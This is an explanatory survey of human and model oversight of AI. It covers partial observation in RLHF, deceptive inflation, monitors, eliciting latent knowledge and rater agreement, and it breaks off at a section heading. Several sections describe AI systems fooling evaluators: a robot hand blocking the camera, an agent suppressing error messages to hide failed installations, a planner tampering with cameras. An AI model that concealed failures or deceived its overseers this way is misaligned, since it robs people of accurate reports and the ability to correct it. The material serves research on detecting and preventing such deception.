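# Human oversight of AI with and without access to the model's evidence

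## What it means for an evaluator to see the model's evidence

Human oversight of AI depends largely on people judging what AI systems produce. They rate answers, check reports and decide whether to accept work. The evaluator, the person or model that judges the output, can sometimes see the same material as the system that produced it, and sometimes only the output.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, might describe a photograph of a kitchen like this: "There are three mugs on the counter. They come from Denmark and date from 1962." An evaluator who has the photograph can count the mugs. The photograph doesn't show where the mugs came from or how old they are, so to judge the second sentence, the evaluator has to recognise the design, search for a catalogue, or guess.

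Engineers who train captioning models already sort claims along these lines. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) splits each caption into single assertions and counts an assertion as correct only if a vision-language model can confirm it from the image and it refers to something a person could physically point to. The share that passes both tests is part of the training reward. The number of mugs would pass, but the Danish origin would fail the first test even if it were true. This rule is sensible for captions but would be a poor one for a general assistant, whose users want many true things that no photograph shows.

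The hypothesis behind this comparison is that, other things equal, evaluators rate answers more accurately when they can inspect what the model based them on. A rating is accurate if it agrees with the facts, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing with other raters. The material an evaluator uses to check an answer may not be what the model based it on. For example, a model might guess that a photograph shows three mugs from what kitchens usually contain. The evaluator can still check the answer against the photograph, even though the model didn't get the answer from it.

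The accuracy of ratings matters because developers train models on them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A mistake that raters make regularly therefore ends up in the training signal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and RLHF teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

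### Four kinds of access

When the input is shared, the model and the evaluator can both inspect the image, document or record in question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes a task of this kind, in which models argue for answers to college-level questions about images, and the model that judges the answers can also view each image.

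Sometimes the evaluator sees only part of a source. Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Advisers who had read the stories could show them short excerpts, which the software marked as word-for-word quotations. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the quotation limits allowed one round of argument to reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story.

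A hidden source is material that the model can inspect and the evaluator cannot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a formal study of training on partial views, gives an everyday example. ChatGPT reads web pages in the background, and the user rates the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the pages.

A closed-book claim is one that the model makes from what it learned in training, with no source in front of it or the evaluator. The date of the mugs is an example, as is the answer to almost any trivia question. Such a claim may still be easy to verify once the evaluator finds a source to check it against.

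Model evaluators face the same gaps in evidence as human ones. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automated judge as a function that takes an output and a fixed packet of context and returns a verdict. The packet may lack two kinds of evidence. One is the state of the outside world, such as the files an AI agent changed or the result of running its code, which corresponds to a hidden source. The other is a fact the judge doesn't know, such as whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information, which corresponds to a closed-book claim. The survey favours judges that retrieve the missing evidence before deciding.

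Whether an evaluator can see the model's evidence depends on the experiment's set-up, not its subject matter. Kenton and colleagues used image questions from the MMMU benchmark and showed the images to both the judge and the models it was judging. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used the same benchmark with a "blind" judge, a text-only model that never receives the image and works from descriptions and arguments written by two "sighted" models. Classifying image tasks as easy to oversee and text tasks as hard would therefore be a mistake.

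### Skill, time, size and willingness

An evaluator can see all of a model's evidence and still be unable to judge it. A radiologist and a receptionist can both see a chest X-ray, but only the radiologist can check a report on it. Casper and colleagues list partial observation among the problems that better methods could fix within RLHF, but they class people's poor judgment of hard tasks, which persists "even given perfect information and extended time", as a fundamental limit. If they are right, giving evaluators the evidence solves the problem of partial observation, but evaluators will still misjudge some hard tasks.

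An evaluator with too little time to read the evidence can look like one without access to it. Michael and colleagues drew on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose hard questions were selected by a timing test. Most readers who had the story for 45 seconds chose the wrong answer, and every reader with unlimited time chose the right one, though both groups had access to the story. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the same dataset with a limit of five minutes for stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. It also used exam questions that call for specialised knowledge, so participants were short of time on one task and knowledge on the other. Casper and colleagues concede that the boundary between having access and lacking it is not sharp, since a rater too rushed or too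 tired to read the document in effect has only a partial view.

Some material is too large to review by any realistic deadline. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) mention a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky and a question about the whole internet. They suggest that models able to examine all of such material should reveal small parts to the judge. Lang and colleagues expect the problem to become more common, because reviewing everything a model read and did takes longer as its tasks grow more complex.

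Some evaluators can see the model's evidence but don't look at it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine conversational AI systems, without giving them instructions about the references the systems supplied. The students rarely opened the references, and most of the time they went by whether the answer sounded plausible. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, yet satisfaction with most systems stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny and pointer movements are a rough proxy for attention, but people also seldom open sources outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and recorded a click on a cited source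 in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary, though many of those users, unlike the students, presumably weren't trying to verify anything.

Having access to evidence is different from inspecting it. An experiment that gives people a document measures the average result across those who read, skimmed or ignored it. A small benefit from access might therefore mean that the evidence was of little use, or that few people used it.

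### Terms from oversight research

Much of the evidence on access comes from research on scalable oversight, which has a somewhat different aim. Researchers in this field look for ways people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Three experimental arrangements recur in this research.

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task without expert help, and the researchers then compare the result with expert judgment or, as Bowman and colleagues did, with an answer key.

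Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models compete to convince a judge of different answers. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In consultancy, the one-sided baseline for debate, a single adviser argues for one answer, and in the standard form the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater deals with one expert who may not be honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position. But a deployed assistant is right more than half the time, so accuracy under consultancy doesn't estimate how well ordinary users do.

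Researchers often hide a document from the judge to imitate a gap in expertise. Kenton and colleagues call this limit artificial and argue that the gap between future systems and people will also involve reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore give their debaters no text that the judges can't see. They rely instead on the gap between a strong model, which argues the case, and human judges who are not experts in the subject.

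Withholding a story from judges helps isolate the effect of access, though this makes the setup less suited to studying superhuman AI. A judge who cannot answer a question about an unread story lacks very little besides the story, since untimed readers of the same story all answered correctly. If a judge lacks expertise instead, showing them the source might not help at all.

### Why the claim has to stay the same

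Suppose raters caught nine in ten errors in descriptions of photographs but only six in ten errors in answers to trivia questions. Seeing the photographs might explain the gap, but the kinds of error might also explain it. A wrong count of the mugs in a photograph is easier to spot than a wrong date for the mugs, whatever evidence the rater has. The two tasks also differ in how often the model is wrong and in how much the raters already know.

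Differences in difficulty can also bias a comparison against the hypothesis. When Kenton and colleagues let their strongest model choose its own answers, it was right on 84% of the closed questions, which come with no source, but on only 71% of the image questions, even though it could see the images, because the image questions were harder for it. Someone who compared a judge's scores on the two sets and attributed the whole difference to access could conclude that seeing the evidence makes judgments worse.

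A study can isolate the effect of seeing the evidence by holding the claim fixed and varying only what the evaluator sees. Kenton and colleagues do this in their reading tasks, where a judge model answers the same questions with and without the article. All four judge models did best when they could read the article themselves rather than rely on advisers who had read it. The judges were language models, not people, but differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

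*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) ran the equivalent experiment with people. It used 200 claims, half of them true, from a set written to fool readers. Eighty people, split into five groups, each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim, and the passages together with the explanation. All five groups judged claims from the same pool, so differences in their accuracy are unlikely to come from the claims themselves.

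*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has a similar design, in which people verify AI answers with a full PDF, with passages retrieved from it, or with explanations that a model wrote. The explanations made people more reliant on the answers and worse at detecting wrong ones. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to give evaluators the source itself rather than another model's account of it. The design also applies to AI agents. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), the judge's instructions differ between conditions only in a final paragraph on the available evidence.

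Even a matched comparison can go wrong in two ways. First, evaluators may already know the answer, so hiding the source does not keep it from them. Michael and colleagues avoided this by using fiction. In 91% of their debates, judges put the chance of either answer between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument. Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary for one of their reading tasks. Second, evaluators who are given evidence may not get all they need. The ten passages that Si and colleagues supplied contained everything needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases, but none of the necessary sentences in 7%.

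## What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a simple form of RLHF to train simulated robots, showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, so that it only appeared to the raters to have a grip. The researchers solved the problem without changing the training method, by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the raters estimate depth.

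If a rater misjudges one clip in ten at random, more ratings will average out the mistakes. But if a rater approves every clip in which the hand blocks the view, training consistently rewards the model for producing such clips, and more ratings only strengthen that incentive.

### A model of rating on a partial view

Lang and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. An AI system acts in steps and produces a state sequence *s*, the complete record of what happened. Each state has a reward, and the return G(*s*) is the sum of the rewards along the sequence. The developers don't know G, so they have to infer it from an evaluator's comparisons between pairs of sequences.

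Suppose first that the evaluator sees everything. The model assumes that she prefers *s* to *s′* with probability

σ(β × [G(*s*) − G(*s′*)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how consistently she picks the better sequence. With β at 1, she picks each of two equally good sequences half the time, and she picks a sequence that is better by 2 points about 88% of the time. Developers can run this calculation backwards, so if she picks one sequence 88% of the time, they can infer that it is better by 2 points. Enough comparisons therefore reveal every difference in return. This determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In this idealised setting, an evaluator with a full view supplies all the information that training needs.

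Now suppose she sees only an observation *o*, such as a video from one angle or a log file. Several state sequences can produce the same observation, so she forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), the probability she assigns to each sequence *s* given *o*. She rates the observation by its expected return, the average of G over those sequences weighted by her belief. Her choices follow the same formula as before, with expected returns in place of actual ones.

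Standard RLHF does not account for this substitution. It treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what happened, so instead of G it learns G_obs(*s*), the return she expects after seeing her view of *s*. A policy is a rule by which the system chooses its actions. Training maximises J_obs, the policy's average return as the evaluator perceives it, rather than J, its average true return. If she sees the whole sequence and believes what she sees, G_obs equals G, and maximising J_obs is the same as maximising J. The analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

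### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can rate a sequence too high or too low. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues average both errors over everything a policy does and use the averages to define two kinds of failure.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it raises the average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. The robot hand fits this definition, which requires false beliefs that serve some purpose other than truth but doesn't require intent from the system.

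A policy shows *overjustification* if it lowers the average underestimation error but has a lower true return, so the evaluator is better informed but gets a worse result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the full hour on it, so they never discuss what to do next.

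Their main theorem connects these failures to training. It assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. If one policy is optimal by J_obs but not by J, and another is optimal by J but not by J_obs, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof uses the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is, J_obs minus J, which equals the policy's average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that training selects looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. The first meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and the second meets the definition of overjustification.

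The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best one. Harm comes from changes in the ranking of policies, so overrating an action is not in itself a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which training selects the best available action even though the evaluator overrates it, and others in which training selects a poor action that she underrates.

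### When it pays to hide an error message

Their main example is an AI agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with a suffix that suppresses error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator values a concealed failure *r* points lower than a visible one.

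A log that mentions only the driver is therefore ambiguous. Either the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or it failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the second explanation, she values the log at 1 − p_hide × (5 + *r*).

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An honest failure shows up in the log and earns −4. A hidden one earns whatever she thinks a silent log is worth. Hiding therefore pays when

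1 − p_hide × (5 + *r*) > −4, or p_hide < 5 / (5 + *r*).

With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures, because a log that showed the failure would make the evaluator certain of it. If the penalty is 5 points, the threshold falls to 1/2. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the installation succeeds, as long as failure is possible.

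The following values assume that the installation works half the time, that *r* is 1 and that p_hide is 0.5.

| After installing the driver | True value (J) | Value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest-logging policy is the best one, but training selects the hiding policy, which the evaluator overrates by 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents across a range of penalties and beliefs, and the agents' behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts.

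A more suspicious evaluator would solve the problem here but create another when the installation is unlikely to work. If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent does best to stop after the driver. Suppose the chance is one in ten and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is actually worth 1, but she values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly because she can see the log. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the log proves that the agent hid nothing, which makes this a case of overjustification.

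In this case, training doesn't produce the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one. Training teaches the model to conceal errors if the evaluator is trusting and to make pointless attempts if the evaluator is suspicious.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library, under default settings that log only errors. Silence in the log now means either that the NumPy installation worked or that the agent never tried it. A "verbose" setting would record success, but the evaluator finds the long log a nuisance and gives it a penalty of *r* points. When the installation is worth attempting, the default setting is best, but training never selects it. If the evaluator thinks silence is likely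 enough to mean success, the agent skips NumPy and gets the credit without risking a visible error. Otherwise, it uses the verbose setting to prove that it did the work. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 point, the agent's behavior switches when she believes there is a 30% chance that silence means success.

These examples are deliberately small, and their evaluator is a formula. They show that a partial view is enough to produce both failures even when the evaluator is consistent and knows what she wants, but not how often real training goes wrong this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects some less artificial cases. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. The paper also cites experiments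 in which RLHF made a model's errors harder for hurried human raters to spot.

### Correcting for a known blind spot

Standard RLHF goes wrong by assuming that the evaluator saw everything, so developers might do better by giving the training system information about what she saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation task, setting *r* to 1 and supplying the simulated evaluator's exact belief.

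| Task and evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; 50% sure silence hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success; 90% sure silence hides a failure | Attempt and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; 90% sure silence means success | Skip NumPy | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
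| NumPy, 50% chance of success; 10% sure silence means success | Verbose installation | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and the corrected version succeeded in three. It failed in the fourth because the ratings lack the necessary information. Neither too little data nor a wrong belief explains this failure, since the system had unlimited access to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities.

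A second theorem describes what the evaluator's ratings leave undetermined about the true return function. Her choices stay the same if the function is changed by any adjustment that averages to zero, under her belief, for every observation she could receive. No learning method can therefore tell the adjusted function from the true one using her ratings. The adjustment must also be one that rewards on individual states could produce, because returns in the model are built from such rewards. Lang and colleagues call the set of these adjustments the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant.

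In the CUDA task, the ambiguity comes from successful installations. A success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, a reward function that adds 100 points to success with error messages off and subtracts 100 from ordinary success predicts all her choices correctly. An agent trained on it would switch off error messages every time. The corrected system found the right policy in the second CUDA case, but the same ambiguity was present there, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck.

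The NumPy task has no ambiguity because only one log has two explanations, and comparisons among the other logs are enough to work out the value of stopping early. Given that value and the evaluator's belief, the system can calculate the value of a quiet success by subtraction. The system can therefore correct for a blind spot when other observations supply the missing information, and the size of the blind spot matters less than one might expect.

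Where ambiguity remains, modelling the evaluator can make the result worse. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. Two are equally good and look alike to the evaluator, while the third is better and clearly visible. Standard RLHF picks the third. A system that models the evaluator's limited view could learn a reward function that rates one of the lookalikes far above its true value and the other below it to compensate, and then pick the overrated action.

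### Which assumptions matter

The first theorem requires deterministic observations, which excludes noise. Noise is a milder problem than a partial view if developers account for it, and noisy observations of everything can give them more information than perfect observations of only one part. Suppose two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator identifies the action correctly two times in three. The action that looks like the first then has an expected value of 0, and the one that looks like the second has an expected value of 1. Developers can solve these two equations for the two true values, up to a constant. When two events always look identical, developers have only one equation for the two unknowns.

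Changing how the evaluator chooses wouldn't remove the problem either. In another example, two actions lead to the same observation, but the better one occasionally misfires and produces a visibly different result. No rule the evaluator could use to compare observations would lead training to select the better action. If she rates the shared observation higher, training selects the action that always produces it, and if she rates it lower, training selects a third action.

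The result depends more on the assumption about her belief, which is that she interprets a silent log the same way whatever the agent has learned to do. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J for an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how its environment works. In the CUDA table, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hid its errors would read every silent log as a failure. She would then value hiding at 3, its true value, and prefer honest logging at 3.5. She might still misjudge single episodes when the evidence leaves room for doubt, but her errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Raters rarely know what policy produced the output they are rating, and the policy changes throughout training.

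Developers don't know the evaluator's belief precisely. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though how small depends on the case. A more basic difficulty is that nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe the evaluator's belief as a short list of features, each with a strength. Their first example is a child who rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. If developers know how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralising she perceives in each story, they can solve four equations to find that she likes non-linear storytelling and scariness and dislikes the other two. In general, the ambiguity disappears if weighted combinations of the feature profiles the evaluator perceives can reproduce the profile of every possible outcome.

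In their next example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and can read every line, but she misses a security vulnerability in one block and notices none in the others. Her ratings therefore don't reflect how she values vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them fits the ratings perfectly. In this model, failing to understand what she sees has the same effect as not seeing it. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that she does notice resolves the ambiguity, as long as the developers know that she missed the other one. That is a demanding condition, since they would have to find the flaw themselves. Lang and Forré relax it by allowing a stand-in for the evaluator's true beliefs, if the stand-in is flexible enough to represent them and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they present this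 as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments.

The original model assumes that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes an AI system that reports on its own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing. The model also omits what happens after the interaction ends. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from *human misprediction*, in which users rate advice before they have experienced its consequences, and proposes simulating those consequences before asking for feedback. Showing users everything the AI system read would not address misprediction.

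A system may restrict what an evaluator sees even when they share the same goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that interferes with what a person can observe, and finds that even the assistant's best response may involve interference. Interfering can communicate something only the assistant knows. It can also draw out the person's preferences when she decides on immediate reward alone, though this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants. Even when interference helps, it also destroys useful information.

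### Giving another model the full record

If people lack the time to inspect everything an agent did, another model might do it for them. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins by restating Lang and colleagues' result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs minus J. A worse policy can receive the highest evaluation only if its error exceeds the best policy's error by at least the difference between their true returns.

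Li and colleagues propose a way to remove that advantage. A monitor reads the complete record of the agent's actions and writes a critique that either alleges deception or clears the agent. A fixed verifier checks the critique against the record. Supported allegations reward the monitor and penalize the agent, while false allegations and missed deceptions penalize the monitor. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, deception no longer benefits the agent if the expected penalty is larger than the advantage gained from evaluation error. In the first CUDA table that advantage is 1.5 points, so an expected penalty above 1.5 points would be enough. An imperfect verifier can also work if its errors stay below half the reward for a correct allegation and the remaining penalties are large enough.

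They trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on role-playing, question-answering and online shopping tasks. Their method reduced deception in the role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. On the other two tasks, it raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% and 39.8%. The gains persisted when the monitor was much less capable than the agent, which suggests that seeing the full record can make up for some lack of ability. But both the monitor and the verifier need that record, so the method applies only where one exists.

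### Asking the model what the cameras missed

Sometimes the only trace of what happened is in the AI system itself. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is going on. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally to predict the footage. The paper proposes finding a training method that gets the model to report such facts when people ask.

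The obvious way to train a model to report honestly is to train it on questions that people can answer for themselves and hope that it stays honest on the rest. This is risky because of a distinction that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recalls between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right. But if someone has tampered with a camera the person relies on, the translator reports the tampering, while the simulator describes the reassuring scene on the screen. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

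Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a variable latent for an evaluator if she cannot observe it directly. In their running example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't record sunshine, so developers cannot reward correct answers about it, although the system may be able to infer it well. They show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An honest system and one that imitates the evaluation process can earn identical rewards throughout training and behave differently only later, in situations where the evaluation would be wrong.

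The result means that giving evaluators a perfect view during training would not guarantee honest answers once the system meets questions on which their view is partial. It doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The operator receives all the data the drone does but cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may be able to judge the size and distance of nearby objects far better than the operator can.

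*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make use of what the model knows by deliberately varying the quality of oversight. During training, the model learns to answer under evaluators of differing fidelity, each with its own label. At deployment, users ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The case for this method rests partly on earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern from weaker evaluators to a perfect one. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that it will.

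## How well raters check claims about images and documents they can see

In Lang and colleagues' model, an evaluator who sees everything makes only random mistakes, which average out over more ratings. Real raters with the whole photograph or document in front of them still disagree about much of what they check. Several research groups have measured this disagreement, usually while collecting examples of hallucination (statements that a model's input does not support) to train or test other models. Their studies had no comparison group working without the source, so the results show how consistent raters are when they have the evidence, but not how much the evidence helps them.

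### Marking errors beside the source

A rater typically sees the source next to the model's output and highlights the words that the source contradicts or fails to support. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used this procedure to build a dataset called M-HalDetect. They had InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, describe each of 4,000 photographs four times. Ten annotators, who had each scored at least 85% on practice tasks, labelled segments of the descriptions, often shorter than a sentence, as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis". The last label covered interpretation that nobody can check against the picture, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. Annotators could skip a few words in a crowded sentence, and unmarked text counted as accurate, so the data don't distinguish an overlooked error from a phrase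 that someone checked and approved.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to documents. Six language models produced 17,790 responses by answering questions from retrieved passages, describing restaurants and nightspots from business records, and summarising news articles. Two annotators, who could see the source text on the same page, independently marked each response, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. In one example, the source states that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The source contains everything needed to catch the mistake, but a hurried reader could miss it because both numbers appear there.

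Ratings of this kind measure whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Niu and colleagues told annotators to mark details missing from the source even if they might be correct, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, and recorded these cases with a separate tag. Like the captioning rule that would reject the mugs' Danish origin, this instruction means raters don't have to look anything up, but it counts some true statements as errors.

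The guidelines in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) give raters captions and object locations along with each image, so raters don't have to rely entirely on their own reading of it.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers usually assess such labels by how often raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer, but this can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two raters check 100 captions and each flags 10 as wrong, but only 4 of those captions are the same. Both raters approve 84 captions, so they agree on 88 out of 100, but they agree on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them flagged.

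Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who each flagged 10% of captions at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Observed agreement of 88% therefore gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters.

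The result depends on the definition of chance. A "free-marginal" statistic is calculated as if random raters would use each label equally often, regardless of how often the real raters used it. For a yes/no question, chance agreement is then always 50%, and the same two raters score (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.76. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know which statistic a study used could judge the same agreement to be poor or good.

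### Do raters agree that something is wrong?

In Niu and colleagues' study, the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses when judging each response as a whole. Hallucinations appeared in 43.1% of responses, which is close enough to half that the choice of correction for chance agreement makes little difference. If each annotator flagged about that share, kappa is 0.83 and free-marginal kappa is 0.84.

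Agreement was much lower in a newer dataset of images. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 human-written answers containing deliberate mistakes. People wrote 400 of the human-written answers from scratch and produced the rest by translation with manual correction. The dataset covers Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators, mostly university students, marked each answer beside its image. Their agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination, measured by free-marginal alpha, was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.46 for model answers that another model had selected as likely to contain particular errors, and 0.57 for the human-written answers.

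In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three annotators judged whether answers to prompts about images were correct. In pilot rounds, all three agreed 61% of the time. Some annotators had flagged details that the picture couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and the rate at which all three agreed rose to 75%. Since the annotators could see the picture throughout, this suggests that some of the earlier disagreement was about what should count as an error.

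For yes/no questions, these statistics can be converted to a common scale, the percentage of rater pairs that agree. When three raters are not unanimous, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so 75% unanimity means that about 83% of pairs agree.

| Ratings | Pairs of raters who agree | Free-marginal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, answers based on text | 91.8% | 0.84 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, pilot instructions | 74.0% | 0.48 |
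| Yasunaga and colleagues, final instructions | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| Mickus and colleagues, random model answers | 70.5% | 0.41 |
| Mickus and colleagues, preselected model answers | 73.0% | 0.46 |
| Mickus and colleagues, human-written answers | 78.5% | 0.57 |

The table doesn't show that documents are easier to check than images, because the studies also differed in their material and raters. Niu and colleagues kept only questions about daily life, with three short passages each, and hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields. Mickus and colleagues chose images and questions meant to provoke mistakes, including three-legged cats and questions about things that aren't in the picture.

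Comparisons within the image dataset are more informative, because the same annotators rated all three sets. They agreed most on the human-written mistakes, but the writers, unlike deployed models, were told to make each mistake discoverable from the image without a web search and to include only one type of error per answer. Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answer, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3. A single agreement figure is therefore a poor guide to how reliably people can check claims about images in general.

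Raters do better when the task directs them to the possible error. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers of each language compared a model's original text with an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination and, if so, what type. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.83. The raters could find the suspicious words by comparing the two versions, whereas someone checking an ordinary answer has to consider every claim in it.

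### Which words, and what kind of error?

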